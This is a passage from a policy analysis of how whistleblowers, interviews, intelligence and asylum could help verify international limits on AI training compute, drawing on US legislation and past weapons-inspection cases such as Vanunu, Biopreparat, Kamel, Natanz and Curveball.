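The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Grassley introduced in May 2025, would give the technician some of the protection they lack, because it covers independent contractors as well as current and former employees of AI companies. The Legal 500 reported that the bill was still pending on 5 November 2026, after Grassley tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. The bill would give people six years to bring a claim but would not offer rewards. It has support from both parties and from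 22 whistleblower and AI groups.

The bill would protect reports of security weaknesses that could let foreign entities acquire AI technology, breaches of federal law on AI, and failures to respond appropriately to a specific danger. No federal law requires companies to report training compute, so reporting a hidden training run would not in itself qualify for protection. The bill would protect the technician if he knew the site was insecure or the model was dangerous, but it might not if he knew only that the company was using a very large amount of compute.

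The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would reward people who report breaches of US export controls, including the smuggling of AI chips. According to the *Issue Brief* from IAPS, an AI policy think tank, the Act follows the SEC's whistleblower programme. The version in the Congressional Record (2026) for 20 May would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fine the government collects. They would not have to be US citizens, and they could report anonymously through a lawyer, although they might have to identify themselves to receive an award. The Commerce Department would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible.

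The awards could be large. Under current law, the civil penalty for an export violation can reach twice the value of the transaction. For an illegal $120 million server order, like the one the smuggler described in the CNAS account, the maximum penalty would be $240 million, and the award would be between $24 million and $72 million. But the bill bases awards on money collected, and a smuggler's foreign shell company may never pay.

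The bill would also entitle whistleblowers who suffer retaliation to reinstatement and double back pay. Staff who learned of the violation through compliance or internal audit work would generally be eligible for an award only if they had first told the company and waited 120 days. There are exceptions, such as when the company is obstructing an investigation. Without an exception, an internal auditor who discovered a 90-day training run on smuggled chips on its first day would have to wait until after the run had ended to report it and claim an award.

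The Senate passed the bill unanimously, according to the Office of Senator Mike Rounds' *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had already approved its own version by 43 votes to 1 in April 2026, the latest step listed in wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. Congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach three other chip bills to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* names them as the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act. The whistleblower bill is not among them, so its prospects for this year look poor.

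Bills that have not passed both chambers expire when the new Congress begins in January 2027. Members could reintroduce them, and Democrats will then control both chambers. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the new majorities to push for rules on frontier models, but says the timing is uncertain because government will be divided. Those rules could come through the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting to require disclosures and audits when companies use AI systems to help build new ones, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). If a federal requirement of this kind covered compute, insiders could report breaches of it as violations of law.

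### Arguments against wider protection

Companies have good reasons to worry about trade secrets. A rival that learned how many chips a developer used, for how long and at what utilisation could estimate the developer's costs and perhaps copy its approach. A foreign government might be even more interested in the location of a large cluster. Such details are more likely to leak if the law encourages more people to give them to officials.

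This is a strong objection to protecting public disclosures but a weaker one to protecting confidential reports, because a regulator can investigate a hidden run without publishing anything about it. SB 53 requires the Attorney General to strongly consider trade secrets and national security before passing a report to other agencies, and the chip bill would restrict what Commerce officials could reveal about a whistleblower. These safeguards are incomplete, because the chip bill would also let the Commerce Department share a whistleblower's information with foreign law enforcement under whatever confidentiality assurances it considered appropriate, and any government database could be hacked.

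Wider protection would probably also produce more false reports. Few would be deliberate, and lawmakers already have ways to discourage deliberate ones. The chip bill would deny protection to anyone who knowingly lied, require people seeking an award to submit their information under penalty of perjury, and let officials bar people who repeatedly file reports that aren't credible. The EU directive requires member states to penalise people who knowingly make false reports.

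Honest mistakes are harder to prevent, because an employee can easily confuse a company's total research compute with the compute used for a single training run. Suppose the present rules led to 10 accurate reports and 40 mistaken ones each year, and wider protection raised these to 20 and 120. The share of accurate reports would fall from 20% to about 14%, but officials would learn of twice as many hidden runs. Whether that was worthwhile would depend on how easily they could dismiss the 120 mistaken reports. If they could compare each report with a confidential declaration from the company, many mistakes might take an afternoon to resolve. Without a declaration, they might have to demand records from an innocent company each time.

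Some employers prefer staff to report internally first, so that the company can correct an honest error before regulators get involved. That seems reasonable when two teams have counted compute differently, but it is a poor rule for deliberate concealment, because it gives the company time to move chips or edit logs. California and the EU let employees choose between internal and external channels, so no one has to decide in advance whether the company made a mistake or is hiding something.

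A more direct remedy would be to require developers to report large training runs confidentially to a regulator. Hiding a run would then be a violation, and California's existing law would protect the procurement officer as well as the researcher. The technician would still need a law that covers contractors. The burden would fall mostly on honest companies, which would have to hand over some of their most valuable secrets every time they trained a large model, while a company determined to hide a run could leave it out of the report.

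## Reporting on state projects and across borders

The laws described so far protect sources by making employers compensate or rehire them. They offer little help when a state is hiding the compute, because the same government writes the secrecy laws, employs the investigators and runs the prisons. Even the EU's broad whistleblower directive leaves national rules on classified information in place, and the EU AI Act doesn't apply to systems built only for military or national security purposes.

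Suppose the United States and China have signed a treaty requiring each to declare its large data centres, and each has hidden one. An engineer at either site could expose the violation, but the two engineers would face different laws.

### What an American with a security clearance may report

If the American engineer tells a newspaper or a foreign inspector, prosecutors can charge them under the Espionage Act of 1917, which carries up to ten years in prison for each unauthorised disclosure of national defence information. The act has no public-interest defence. Reality Winner, one of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample who lost their anonymity, was sentenced to five years and three months for sending one classified report to a news outlet. Giving such information to a foreign government in order to help it can carry a life sentence or, in some cases, the death penalty.

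The engineer does have a lawful route inside the American government. If an intelligence agency runs the site, the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 lets the agency's employees and contractors take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, an internal watchdog. The term covers serious violations of law in classified intelligence activities and false statements to Congress about them, but not policy disagreements. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the report seems credible. If it does, the agency head has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general rejects it, the engineer may approach the committees directly, after giving notice and agreeing to follow the agency's instructions for secure contact.

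Other laws forbid agencies from punishing people for using this route, for example by revoking their security clearance. But an agency can still delay a report. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence withheld from Congress a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, although the inspector general had found it urgent and credible. The committees learned that the complaint existed because the inspector general told them.

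This system is designed to stop agencies from deceiving their own government. If the president had ordered the secret data centre and the committees knew about it, they would learn nothing new from the engineer's report and would not have to inform China. Without a treaty, the engineer might have nothing to report, since no federal law requires the government to disclose its training compute.

### What a source in China risks

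The Chinese engineer has no comparable route to a body outside the leadership's control. China's constitution lets citizens report unlawful conduct by officials to state bodies, but those bodies answer to the Communist Party, whose leaders would probably have approved the project.

China's Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, covers science, technology and economic development as well as defence, so it could apply to a cluster at a nominally private company. The revised law also protects "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could cause harm if they leaked. Giving state secrets to a foreign organisation normally carries five to ten years in prison, and the most serious cases can bring a life sentence or the death penalty. The law makes no exception for information that reveals a treaty violation. When people leave secret posts, the state also restricts their foreign travel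 and choice of jobs for a "declassification period".

Penalties like these probably lower each insider's chance of speaking below the 0.1% and 1% a year used earlier. If the chance were 0.01% a year, a project known to 287 people would have less than a 3% chance of producing a disclosure in a year, and a year without one would lower a 20% probability that such a project exists only to 19.5%.

### A programme that the suspected state helps to run

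A state can also stop a willing source from reaching anyone. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) warn in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that a determined government might physically or digitally block employees from contacting the verifier. Encryption and anonymous browsing give little protection against a camera above the desk or a laptop that the state has tampered with.

Baker and colleagues therefore propose a programme based on visits in person, which a treaty would require each state to allow:

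1. The verifier opens an office near the employees' workplace, in a building that it guards itself.
2. The state regularly sends the relevant employees there, whether or not they have anything to report, so a visit is not a sign of disloyalty.
3. All visits last the same time. Someone with a long story to tell therefore doesn't stand out from colleagues with nothing to say.
4. Each employee privately checks the parts of the state's declaration that concern their own work, using the supervised computer described earlier. The verifier takes a short code calculated from the files, which shows whether employees are seeing the same declaration that the state submitted elsewhere.
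5. An employee who suspects a violation can describe it in general terms and say where to look, but can't hand over models, data or code.
6. If independent evidence confirms the report, the employee may receive a reward. This condition is meant to discourage false allegations.

For a single project, half-hour visits by 287 people every three months would take only 574 hours a year, roughly a third of one full-time interviewer's work. At a supplier with 100,000 employees they would take 200,000 hours, so Baker and colleagues would mainly invite the staff most likely to know something. Visits every three months might also reveal a training run in time for the verifier to stop it. An engineer who learned of a 90-day run on its first day would wait 45 days on average for their next visit.

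The state could leave people off the list or send impostors. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the list with publications and social media, testing whether visitors have the knowledge their jobs require, and checking that the number of staff is normal for the work. Any genuine employee among the visitors could also reveal the deception. Specialists who could help a state defeat monitoring devices might be few enough for the verifier to identify without the state's list. One academic interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that the United States has only 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students.

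Baker and colleagues mainly doubt whether rewards, training and public support from leaders could overcome a state's determined efforts to compartmentalize the work and staff it with loyal people.

Equal visits hide who made a report, but the verifier's next step may reveal it. If 12 people visit on Monday and inspectors ask about a particular hall on Friday, the state has a short list of suspects. The verifier could wait, or ask about several other halls at the same time, but waiting gives the training run more time to finish. The reward also depends on evidence that the state may be able to remove. A technician could truthfully report 40,000 hidden chips and receive nothing because the state emptied the hall before inspectors arrived.

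Both countries would also have to change their secrecy laws so that a report to the verifier counted as authorised. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that leaders should publicly encourage whistleblowing and declare that joining a covert project is a serious offence even if a superior orders it. It cites as a precedent a 1973 directive in which CIA director James Schlesinger ordered staff to report activities outside the agency's charter. Such an order could reassure a nervous engineer, but a leader who intended to cheat could also issue one.

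### Interviews with people who did not plan to disclose anything

An interview can reveal a violation even when no one chooses to blow the whistle. Suppose a cluster manager tells inspectors that a hall was closed for repairs throughout March, but a technician, asked separately about ordinary maintenance, remembers replacing failed chips there every week that month. One of them may have remembered the wrong month, but the conflict gives the verifier a reason to ask for the hall's electricity records.

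Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, doubt that interviews would work against a determined state. An interview helps only if the person knows something relevant and is either willing to reveal it or bad at hiding it. A treaty can oblige people to tell the truth, but the state can keep those who know about a violation away from inspectors or choose interviewees who will lie.

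Proposals also differ on where interviews should happen and who should supervise them. Scher and Thiergart want neutral locations and guarantees of safety. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that the researcher's own country might oversee the interview to guard against misconduct by inspectors. That would make it harder for a foreign official to press the researcher for secrets, but few people would admit to working on a covert project in front of their own government. Baker and colleagues would limit interviews to agreed questions, which might let the state's representatives stay out of the room.

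Better lie detection could make interviews more useful. The CIA and NSA require their staff to take polygraph tests, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* acknowledges that scientists have not shown the tests to be reliable for screening. It argues that even a weak signal could justify further investigation.

Very few of the people tested would be guilty, so most of those flagged would be innocent. Suppose inspectors test 10,000 researchers, 20 of whom work on a hidden project, and the test flags 80% of those 20 and 5% of everyone else. It would flag 16 people from the project and 499 others, so only about 3% of those flagged would be guilty. A positive result might justify a second interview, but not an accusation. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing better lie detectors because governments could abuse them.

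### Intelligence that other states cannot examine

Intelligence agencies can recruit people inside a project, intercept messages or break into computers without the suspected state's permission. Baker and colleagues would leave this work to national agencies, which have decades of experience, because allowing an international body to spy would expose its members to new risks.

Other states usually can't check this evidence. Harack and colleagues describe a "disclosure dilemma" in which a government that reveals what it knows may also reveal how it found out. A government may therefore make an accusation without giving its evidence, as the American official did over DeepSeek's Blackwell chips. Other states then have to judge the accuser's honesty and competence as well as the accusation.

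Baker and colleagues suggest that countries with weak intelligence services could rely on the great powers to watch each other, since the United States and China would each want to catch the other cheating. I think this rivalry is a good reason to expect both to look for violations, but it doesn't make every accusation credible, because a rival might also gain from a false one.

Intelligence is more useful to other countries when it tells the verifier where to look. If an agency gives inspectors an address and they find 40,000 undeclared chips there, everyone can examine the result and the agency doesn't have to name its source. This works less well for a training run that has already finished, since inspectors may find only an ordinary data centre. Harack and colleagues also warn that even great powers can't count on their intelligence being reliable, because security practices change. Two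 rivals may also differ in how much they know about each other's projects, so one could be much more confident than the other that the treaty was working.

### Asylum and visas

For someone facing prison, a safe place to live may matter more than money. Scher and Thiergart recommend guaranteeing asylum to people who report treaty violations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* would extend the guarantee to their families, and Harack and colleagues suggest permanent sanctuary in a third country aligned with neither side.

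Ordinary refugee law offers less certainty. The 1951 Refugee Convention protects people outside their own country who have a well-founded fear of persecution for reasons such as political opinion. An engineer whose government wants to prosecute them for revealing secrets might qualify. In the United States, the CIA Act of 1949 also lets officials admit up to 100 people a year, including close family, in the interests of national security or intelligence. Admission is at the officials' discretion, so an engineer could not rely on it when deciding whether to speak.

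An asylum guarantee only helps people who can leave their country. China's travel restrictions could keep an engineer there for years after they left a secret job, and a government could threaten relatives the guarantee doesn't cover. Leaving the country would also reveal the source's identity to the state. Asylum is therefore most useful as a fallback for a source who has already lost their anonymity, and a treaty would need to promise safe passage from the verifier's office to another country. A state might find safe passage harder to accept than the office.

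### How much the proposals rely on insiders

Researchers disagree about how much weight a treaty should put on insiders.

| Proposal | Role of insiders | Main difficulty or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | One of ten verification methods | Secrecy, small teams and blocked contact |
| Scher and Thiergart | Likely a key part of verification, feasible in under a year | Reporting channels must withstand intense state surveillance |
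| Harack and colleagues | Useful in open settings such as academic research | Unsuitable for militaries and secret government projects |
| Baker and colleagues | One of six largely independent layers | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* | With intelligence gathering, likely the most effective way to find covert projects | Secret data centres remain the hardest problem |

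Wasil and colleagues class whistleblowers as "national technical means", an arms control term for methods that a state can use without its rival's permission. The label fits an engineer who escapes abroad or a local resident who notices an unusual building. But for cases where whistleblowers are blocked from making contact, Wasil and colleagues propose regular in-person interviews, which need the rival's consent. A verifier that expects to have both sources should plan for losing the interviews if relations break down.

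Scher and Thiergart's estimate of less than a year seems reasonable for opening an office and passing an asylum rule. Receiving a report from a military laboratory might take many years, because people there would first have to come to trust that the state could neither identify them nor reach their families.

The sharpest disagreement is between Harack and colleagues and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. Harack and colleagues deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, including that treaties may have to cover very sensitive military uses of AI. They point out that a state has almost unlimited ways to influence its own staff and nobody can prove it has not used them. They prefer to rely mostly on devices in data centres and a computing facility that both sides have checked.

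*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* considers projects whose data centres nobody has found, so nobody can attach devices to their chips. Its ranking of whistleblowers and intelligence above other methods is therefore compatible with Harack and colleagues' doubts. Insider disclosures may be the best way to find a secret military project and still usually fail to reveal it. They would fail more often if AI systems took over most of the research, as the paper expects.

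### Whether a state would agree

The obvious objection is that such a programme invites espionage. Every few months, foreign officials would meet many of a country's best AI engineers in private, in a building that the host government could not monitor. The officials would also have a list of the people most worth recruiting. An intelligence service might recruit them with offers of money and a new life abroad. Harack and colleagues note that if an engineer defected, the other side could learn every important secret that person knew.

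Baker and colleagues think governments might still accept a formal programme, because they may see it as legitimate, unlike spying. Staff from a neutral organisation could run the office instead of officials from a rival state. The two sides would agree in advance on what the verifier may ask, and employees could tell their government if an interviewer pressed them for trade secrets.

That last safeguard could also be used for intimidation. Officials allowed to ask employees whether the verifier behaved properly could also ask what the employees told the verifier. A treaty could limit officials to a short written form about the interviewer's conduct, but it could not control what happened in private.

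Harack and colleagues describe an extreme way to protect secrets, in which each visitor gives only a yes or no answer and both sides see the total. This would leave little opportunity for espionage, but the result would be hard to use. With 287 visitors, each with a 0.5% chance of wrongly reporting a violation, 76% of rounds would produce at least one false alarm. The verifier would have to treat a single "yes" with suspicion, even if it came from the one honest witness. Five or more "yes" answers would be convincing, because accidents alone would produce that many in fewer than 2% of rounds, but inspectors still couldn't tell from the total which site to visit.

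States may accept inspectors in a data centre more readily than private conversations with staff. Harack and colleagues think an inspector walking through the building would see little beyond the layout, hardware and connections they came to check. An engineer may also know how the model works, what the military wants it for and which security measures are weak.

This gives honest states a good reason to refuse private conversations, so a refusal would be weak evidence of cheating. If 60% of compliant states and 90% of cheating states would refuse, a refusal would raise a 20% estimated probability of cheating only to 27%. A treaty could make refusal itself a violation, but a state worried about espionage might then decline to sign.

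States could start with a smaller programme. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* points out that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty left inspection details to separate arrangements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency. An AI treaty could similarly establish a right to report violations and leave the list of covered workplaces to later negotiation. Commercial developers, chip suppliers and cloud companies would be easier to include at first than military laboratories. Their employees might notice missing chips or an unexplained contract, but a state could accept this arrangement and hide a training run in a military laboratory.

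## What weapons treaties show about insider evidence

States have hidden nuclear and biological weapons programmes for decades, and insiders have exposed several of them. Other insiders invented their stories, and one senior official told the truth about his country's weapons but almost nobody believed him. Most public claims about AI compute remain unresolved, but inspectors or governments eventually established the main facts in several of the weapons cases, so the sources' claims can be checked against them.

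### Mordechai Vanunu and Israel's plutonium

Mordechai Vanunu was a technician at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona from 1976 to 1985. He worked in an underground plant that extracted plutonium from used reactor fuel and made it into weapon parts. Over two nights in September 1985 he secretly took about 60 photographs, which he later gave to The Sunday Times with detailed notes on how much the plant produced.

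The Sunday Times had recently published forged Hitler diaries and feared another hoax. Its lead reporter, Peter Hounam, recalls in *Mordechai Vanunu* that he checked the story in Sydney for two weeks before bringing Vanunu to London. According to the paper's *Revealed* (1986), it questioned Vanunu for four weeks in all and asked the nuclear physicist Frank Barnaby to look for scientific flaws in his account. Theodore Taylor, a former US bomb designer, studied the photographs and a transcript. Both men found the evidence convincing, and Israel confirmed that Vanunu had worked at Dimona. Israeli agents kidnapped Vanunu before the story appeared on 5 October 1986, and he spent 18 years in prison.

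The physicists could tell that Vanunu knew the process, but it was harder to work out how much plutonium the plant made. At one stage of the process, he said, each litre of liquid contained 170–180 milligrams of plutonium, and the standard flow was 20.9 litres an hour. The plant closed for four months a year and otherwise seems to have run around the clock. From these figures, Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin (2021), in *Plutonium and Tritium Production in Israel's Dimona Reactor, 1964–2020*, calculated

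0.175 grams per litre × 20.9 litres per hour × 24 hours × 242 days ≈ 21 kg a year

They rounded this down to 20 kg to allow for interruptions. But Vanunu also said that the flow often ran well above standard and reached 35 litres an hour, which would give 36 kg, and that workers made nine 130-gram plutonium "buttons" a week, or about 40 kg a year.

| Estimate | Main basis | Plutonium per year | Reactor power |
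|---|---|---|---|
| The Sunday Times | Vanunu's testimony; matches the button count | 40 kg | 150 MW |
| Glaser and Miller | Flow of 35 litres an hour | 36 kg | 140 MW |
| Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin | Flow of 20.9 litres an hour | 20 kg | 86 MW |
| Albright | Reactor power | About 15–20 kg at full power | At most 70 MW |

The higher figures require a much more powerful reactor than the one France supplied, which could originally run at about 40 MW. In *Estimating Plutonium Production at Israel's Dimona Reactor*, Glaser and Miller (2011) treated 140 MW as a hypothetical maximum. They thought that clearing a backlog of fuel could not fully explain the plant's eight years of high output. Glaser changed his mind in the 2021 paper, which concludes that the higher figures are most likely wrong. According to that paper, the reactor vessel could not practically hold enough fuel, and workers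 might have made some buttons by recycling plutonium from older weapons. Recycling could explain the extra buttons, but not the faster flow at an earlier stage of the process.

Albright (2015), in *Israel's Military Plutonium Inventory*, based his estimate on the reactor instead. He capped its power at 70 MW because an American official had told him that government analysts thought it probably never went higher. He estimated a stock of 660 ± 115 kg by the end of 2014. Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin estimated 830 ± 100 kg by the end of 2020. The six extra years account for perhaps 60–120 kg of the difference.

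Estimating the number of warheads from the amount of plutonium added another uncertainty, because Vanunu never claimed to have seen a finished weapon. The Wisconsin Project's *Israel Plutonium Production* assumes 5 kg per bomb, while Vanunu reported about 4.4 kg. Albright's range of 3–5 kg gives a median of 165 weapons, which he reduces to 115 because he assumes Israel did not use all its plutonium. The Sunday Times put the arsenal at 100 to 200 weapons in 1986. The 2021 estimate implies that Israel had about 390 kg of plutonium by that year, enough for 78 bombs at 5 kg each or 98 at 4 kg.

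Satellite images show no new cooling towers at Dimona since 1971, which suggests that the reactor's power did not rise much. But Israel could have upgraded the equipment inside the towers, so the images have not settled the argument.

An engineer's account of an AI cluster could cause the same disagreement. The flow rates of 20.9 and 35 litres an hour differ by a factor of 1.7. If the insider in the earlier 60 MW example had reported a peak number of chips as if it were the average, a correction of that size would reduce the claimed 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP to almost exactly California's threshold. Vanunu's notes also show the value of recording the inputs to an estimate as well as the total. Researchers could recalculate his figures 35 years later because he had given the concentration, flow and operating schedule separately.

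Vanunu's evidence changed outsiders' beliefs more than Israel's behavior. *Israel's Nuclear Inventory* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2020) cites a 1980 study for the US Congress that put Dimona's capacity at 9–10 kg a year. Even the lowest reading of Vanunu's flow figures doubled that estimate. But Israel still neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, and international inspectors cannot visit the site. Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the secret Vanunu exposed did not breach it.

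### The Soviet biological programme

The Soviet Union joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans biological weapons, and then broke it by expanding its programme, partly through a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. He described work on antibiotic-resistant plague and a programme far larger than Western governments had thought.

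Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, later said that the organisation had employed more than 30,000 people. If Pasechnik was the first of them to give the West a detailed account, that is one disclosure in about 15 years, or a crude rate of 0.0002% per person per year. This is half the lowest rate Grimes calculated from American scandals. Most of the staff probably knew only their own work, though, so the rate among people who understood the whole programme would have been higher.

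Britain and the United States used Pasechnik's account to press Soviet leaders in private, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. They saw large fermenters, a chamber for testing explosions and laboratories that seemed excessive for civilian research, but no weapons. Their hosts said the work was for vaccines and defence. At one site, a researcher told the British inspector David Kelly that his laboratory was working with smallpox, which international rules did not allow there, but officials then denied that the work was taking place.

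The visits made Pasechnik's account more credible, but the visitors could not tell from the equipment what the Soviet Union had intended to do with it, because the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). Alibek could say much more about intent because he had helped to prepare the sites for the visitors and to conceal what the sites were for. After he moved to the United States in 1992, he explained how he had done this.

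President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that year that the programme had continued after the treaty took effect. Russia then agreed to let British and American experts visit more civilian sites, which they did in 1993 and 1994. Talks about visiting the military laboratories broke down, so the visits never established that Russia had ended the whole programme. The convention still has no inspection body.

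### Hussein Kamel's two messages

Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had directed Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan in August 1995. UN inspectors had by then been looking for Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear weapons for four years, and had made some progress without him. Earlier that year they had shown Iraqi officials records of Iraq's 1988 imports of bacterial growth media, which far exceeded its civilian needs. In July Iraq admitted making biological agents but still denied putting them into weapons.

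Kamel's defection frightened the Iraqi government into disclosing more, because it did not know what he would say. Within weeks it had led inspectors to a large collection of documents at a farm and blamed him for hiding them. According to the *Case Study* in the 2005 report of the WMD Commission, a US presidential commission on intelligence failures, Iraq eventually declared producing 30,165 litres of biological agent and filling 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads. Inspectors supervised the destruction of its main production site in 1996.

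In an interview in Amman on 22 August 1995, Kamel told UN officials that Iraq had destroyed its weapons after the 1991 Gulf War but had kept some designs and equipment. He was in an excellent position to know. Investigators later found that Saddam Hussein had ordered him to destroy the biological weapons in 1991.

Kamel's statement that the weapons were gone had much less influence. In February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the UN Security Council that Kamel's defection had exposed Iraq's lies about nerve gas, but did not mention this statement. A transcript of the interview became public later that month, shortly before the invasion. After the war, the Iraq Survey Group searched for the weapons and found no biological stockpiles and no substantial chemical ones.

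There was reason to be cautious about Kamel's claim that no weapons remained, because he had spent years deceiving inspectors and Iraq had destroyed the weapons without witnesses, so nobody could count what had been destroyed. His statement that Iraq had made weapons led inspectors to documents and factories, but no single document or site could confirm that none remained. The WMD Commission observes that doubts would have lingered even if intelligence agencies had reached one of Saddam's few confidants who knew the truth. Kamel was such a confidant, and UN inspectors had reached him eight years before the war.

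An engineer who says that a company has dismantled its hidden cluster would have a similar problem. Records of where each chip went would help much more than the engineer's word, but a company that wanted to conceal the cluster might have destroyed those records.

### Natanz

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile group that wants to overthrow the Iranian government, held a press conference in Washington. It announced that Iran was building secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. The group said it had sources inside Iran but did not name them.

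The location was easy to check. The group had described Natanz as a site for producing nuclear fuel, and by December private analysts had used commercial satellite images to identify it as a probable uranium enrichment plant. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that checks states' nuclear declarations, visited and confirmed the site in February 2003, six months after the press conference. They found a pilot plant with about 160 completed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and huge underground halls for many more.

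Intelligence agencies may have known what the announcement revealed before it was made. Several arms control analysts have concluded that the United States was already watching Natanz and had told the IAEA about it. Some journalists have reported that Israel gave the exile group its information, but the group denies this. If the reports are right, the "insider disclosure" was partly a way for a government to publish intelligence without revealing how it had obtained it. The source of the information mattered less to the inspectors than it would have if the claim had been about Iran's intentions, because they could check whether a building existed.

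Even the hidden plant was not clearly a violation, because the rules Iran then followed required it to give the IAEA details of a new plant only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. The stronger evidence came from a workshop in Tehran called Kalaye Electric, where Iran had tested centrifuges with uranium gas without reporting it. Iran did not let the IAEA take samples there until August 2003 and renovated the building in the meantime, but inspectors still found particles of enriched uranium. Iran admitted the tests that October. The IAEA's board formally declared Iran in breach of its obligations in 2005, three years after the press conference.

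### How Curveball's story passed from agency to agency

An Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile factories. Between January 2000 and September 2001, an American military intelligence unit called the Defense HUMINT Service distributed almost 100 reports of his claims. In October 2002, the US intelligence community concluded, mainly from these reports, that Iraq had biological weapons. There were no mobile factories, and Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had made them up.

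The WMD Commission blames a series of failures that began when nobody took responsibility for checking the source known as Curveball. German intelligence would not let American officers question him directly. Defense HUMINT regarded itself as a "conduit" that only passed on reports, and left analysts to judge whether they were true. But an analyst reading a report can tell only whether the story is consistent and technically possible. Someone else has to find out whether the source had the access he claims and why he is talking.

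CIA analysts thought Curveball's descriptions were detailed and feasible. His story also matched their existing belief that Iraq had moved its weapons work into vehicles to evade inspectors. When satellite images showed a wall across the route his trucks supposedly took, analysts speculated that Iraq had put it up temporarily to deceive them. They could have used the same reasoning to dismiss almost any image that contradicted him. A verifier who expects a company to be hiding chips could likewise treat an empty hall as evidence of good concealment.

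American officials had warnings about the man himself. The only one who met him before the war saw him in May 2000 and noticed that he had a severe hangover and spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none. In April 2002 a second foreign intelligence service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, although it was inclined to believe much of his reporting. That autumn a German representative told a CIA division chief over lunch, "You don't want to see him because he's crazy." The chief passed this on but did not think it very important because he assumed there were other sources.

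Besides Curveball, three sources had reported on the mobile factories, each only once. One took back his story in October 2003. American intelligence had formally identified another as a fabricator in May 2002 but had not withdrawn his report, so analysts used it again two months later. The official estimate cited "multiple" sources for its conclusion without revealing how heavily it relied on Curveball. The Los Angeles Times (2004) reported that the CIA counted satellite photographs of farm buildings as corroboration, even though they showed no mobile factories. The buildings were almost as likely to exist if Curveball was lying, so the photographs had a likelihood ratio close to one.

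*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* describes how two spies who had each worked on the American plutonium bomb separately gave its design to the Soviet Union. Having two sources reassured Soviet leaders that the FBI had not planted the design.

Sources disagree about who was most at fault. The commission found no evidence that politicians had pressed analysts to change their conclusions. But in the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'*, German officials accuse the Bush administration and the CIA of repeatedly exaggerating Curveball's claims. They say he never claimed to have made biological weapons or seen anyone else make them. This is hard to reconcile with the commission's account, in which he said he had been present at an accident with a biological agent that killed several colleagues. The original transcripts might have resolved the difference, but the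 National Security Archive reports that the Germans refused to let the CIA see them or to certify his information.

The CIA first questioned Curveball in March 2004, a year after the invasion. According to a document released by the National Archives, three days of interviews convinced the questioners that he had no access after May 1997 to the site where he said Iraq kept a mobile factory. It had taken more than four years to do this basic check of what he could have seen, and the CIA formally withdrew his reports in May 2004.

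### How the IAEA follows up outside information

The IAEA has to decide what to do with claims like these without its own intelligence service. Its statute asks member states for information that might help its work, and its governing board confirmed in 1992 that the agency may seek access to undeclared sites. It also uses news reports, trade data and commercial satellite images. Wasil and colleagues note that it routinely uses such images to check what states have told it and to plan inspections.

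The IAEA compares a tip with the state's declarations and other evidence, and normally asks the state to explain any conflict. A tip doesn't count as proof of a violation, and the agency can reject it. When the United States handed over documents that supposedly showed Iraq buying uranium from Niger, the IAEA quickly concluded that they were forgeries. According to the WMD Commission, the documents had forged signatures and the wrong titles for officials, and one gave the date of a meeting as "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. American agencies had been able to examine the papers since October 2002 but had not tested them properly.

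States that supply intelligence often limit what the IAEA may show to the accused state. From 2005 the agency received documents about suspected Iranian work on nuclear weapons. Iran complained that it could not see all the originals and called the material fabricated. In 2011 the IAEA judged the information credible overall, partly because it came from more than ten countries and was consistent with what the agency had learned itself. This was stronger corroboration than the "multiple sources" in the Curveball case only if the countries had not copied one another, which outsiders could not check.

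Access depends on what the state has agreed to:

- Under a standard safeguards agreement, routine inspections cover declared nuclear material and the places that hold it.
- An optional agreement called the Additional Protocol lets inspectors visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours elsewhere on a site they are already visiting. They can also ask to take environmental samples at any other location. The state may restrict what they see to protect commercial or military secrets, but it must make reasonable efforts to answer their questions in another way.
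- If ordinary access is not enough, the agency can request a "special inspection" of a suspect site. The state still has to let the inspectors in. If it refuses, the IAEA's board can find it in breach and report it to the UN Security Council.

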